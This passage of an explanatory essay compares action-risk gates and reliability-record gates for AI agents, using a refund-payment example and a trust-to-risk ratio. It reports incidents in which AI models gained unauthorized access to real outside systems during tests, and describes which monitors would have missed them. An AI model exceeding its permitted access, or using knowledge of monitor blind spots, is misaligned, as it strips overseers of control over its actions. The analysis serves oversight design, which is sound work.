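Sometimes an instruction still describes what people intended, but the environment has changed. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests of a kind the company runs regularly. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left it connected.

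A similarity score based on the instructions would have missed the change, as with Singh and colleagues' altered tasks. But the agents in Anthropic's incidents encountered evidence of the change as they worked. Separate copies of one model were much more likely to conclude that the system was real when researchers showed them that model's tool outputs one at a time, without the earlier context. A detector that compared tool outputs with those from earlier tests might also have detected the change, though Anthropic doesn't report trying one.

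Anthropic tested other monitors on the three incidents it had examined in depth. Auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed one, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Three incidents are too few to estimate an error rate, but they support the decision to withhold the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier. An action gate also doesn't have to detect a change of environment if its rules forbid the action in both environments.

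### Action risk, similarity or both?

Gates that judge the action have better evidence behind them so far. Anthropic has tested auto mode on real work and measured both false alarms and misses. Among the similarity gates, GEM's escalation improved accuracy but was not compared with a random baseline, and the proposals to give each skill its own trust level include no outcome data. None of these studies compared the two kinds of gate on the same tasks, so the evidence doesn't show which would prevent more failures.

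Action gates can also miss mistakes in authorized actions, which a reliability record can help predict. If the payment agent misreads a total and pays $8,000 instead of $3,000, the action is ordinary and authorized, but the amount is wrong. Auto mode isn't designed to catch the equivalent mistake in software, since edits inside a project skip the classifier even if they introduce a bug. A record of similar invoices is evidence about this sort of mistake. It is much weaker evidence about whether the agent will do something nobody asked for, especially if nothing in the recorded work would have prompted it to.

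One way to combine them is to weigh trust against risk. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, propose this ratio:

safety margin = (trust in the information × trust in the plan) / risk of the action

The agent acts alone if the margin is high, asks the user if it is moderate, and stops if it is low. For example, if trust in the emailed bank details is 0.3 and trust in the agent's plan is 0.9, their product is 0.27. Dividing that by the risk of each action gives a margin of 2.7 for drafting the refund (risk 0.1) and 0.3 for sending the money (risk 0.9). With thresholds of 1 and 2, the agent could draft the refund alone but would stop before sending the money.

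With a ratio, enough trust can outweigh any risk, so a company that took its trust score from the 300 invoices could still end up approving the refund. Taneja and Weber's gate avoids this by never making certain unrecoverable actions automatic, however good the record. More generally, a company can let an agent act alone only if the action gate allows it and the record covers that kind of task, so that the record can restrict the agent but not override the gate.

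Such a double gate stops everything that either gate would stop alone, but it also combines their false alarms. If the action gate wrongly stops 0.4% of harmless actions and an out-of-distribution detector wrongly flags 5%, up to 5.4% of harmless actions go to a reviewer, nearly all because of the detector. The second gate may also catch less than expected. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so adding their refusals to auto mode's would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

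It therefore seems sensible to check similarity only for actions that could do real harm, and to base the check on task categories that someone has defined with the likely failures in mind. The studies here haven't tested this approach. CORA comes closest, but it doesn't check whether the agent has a record on the kind of task involved.

For the refund, the agent could read the request, find the original invoice and prepare the payment without interruption. The gate would stop the agent when it tried to send money to an account it had never paid. The clerk would then have one question to answer, and could do so by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. People may give such questions more thought than a stream of small ones. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval.
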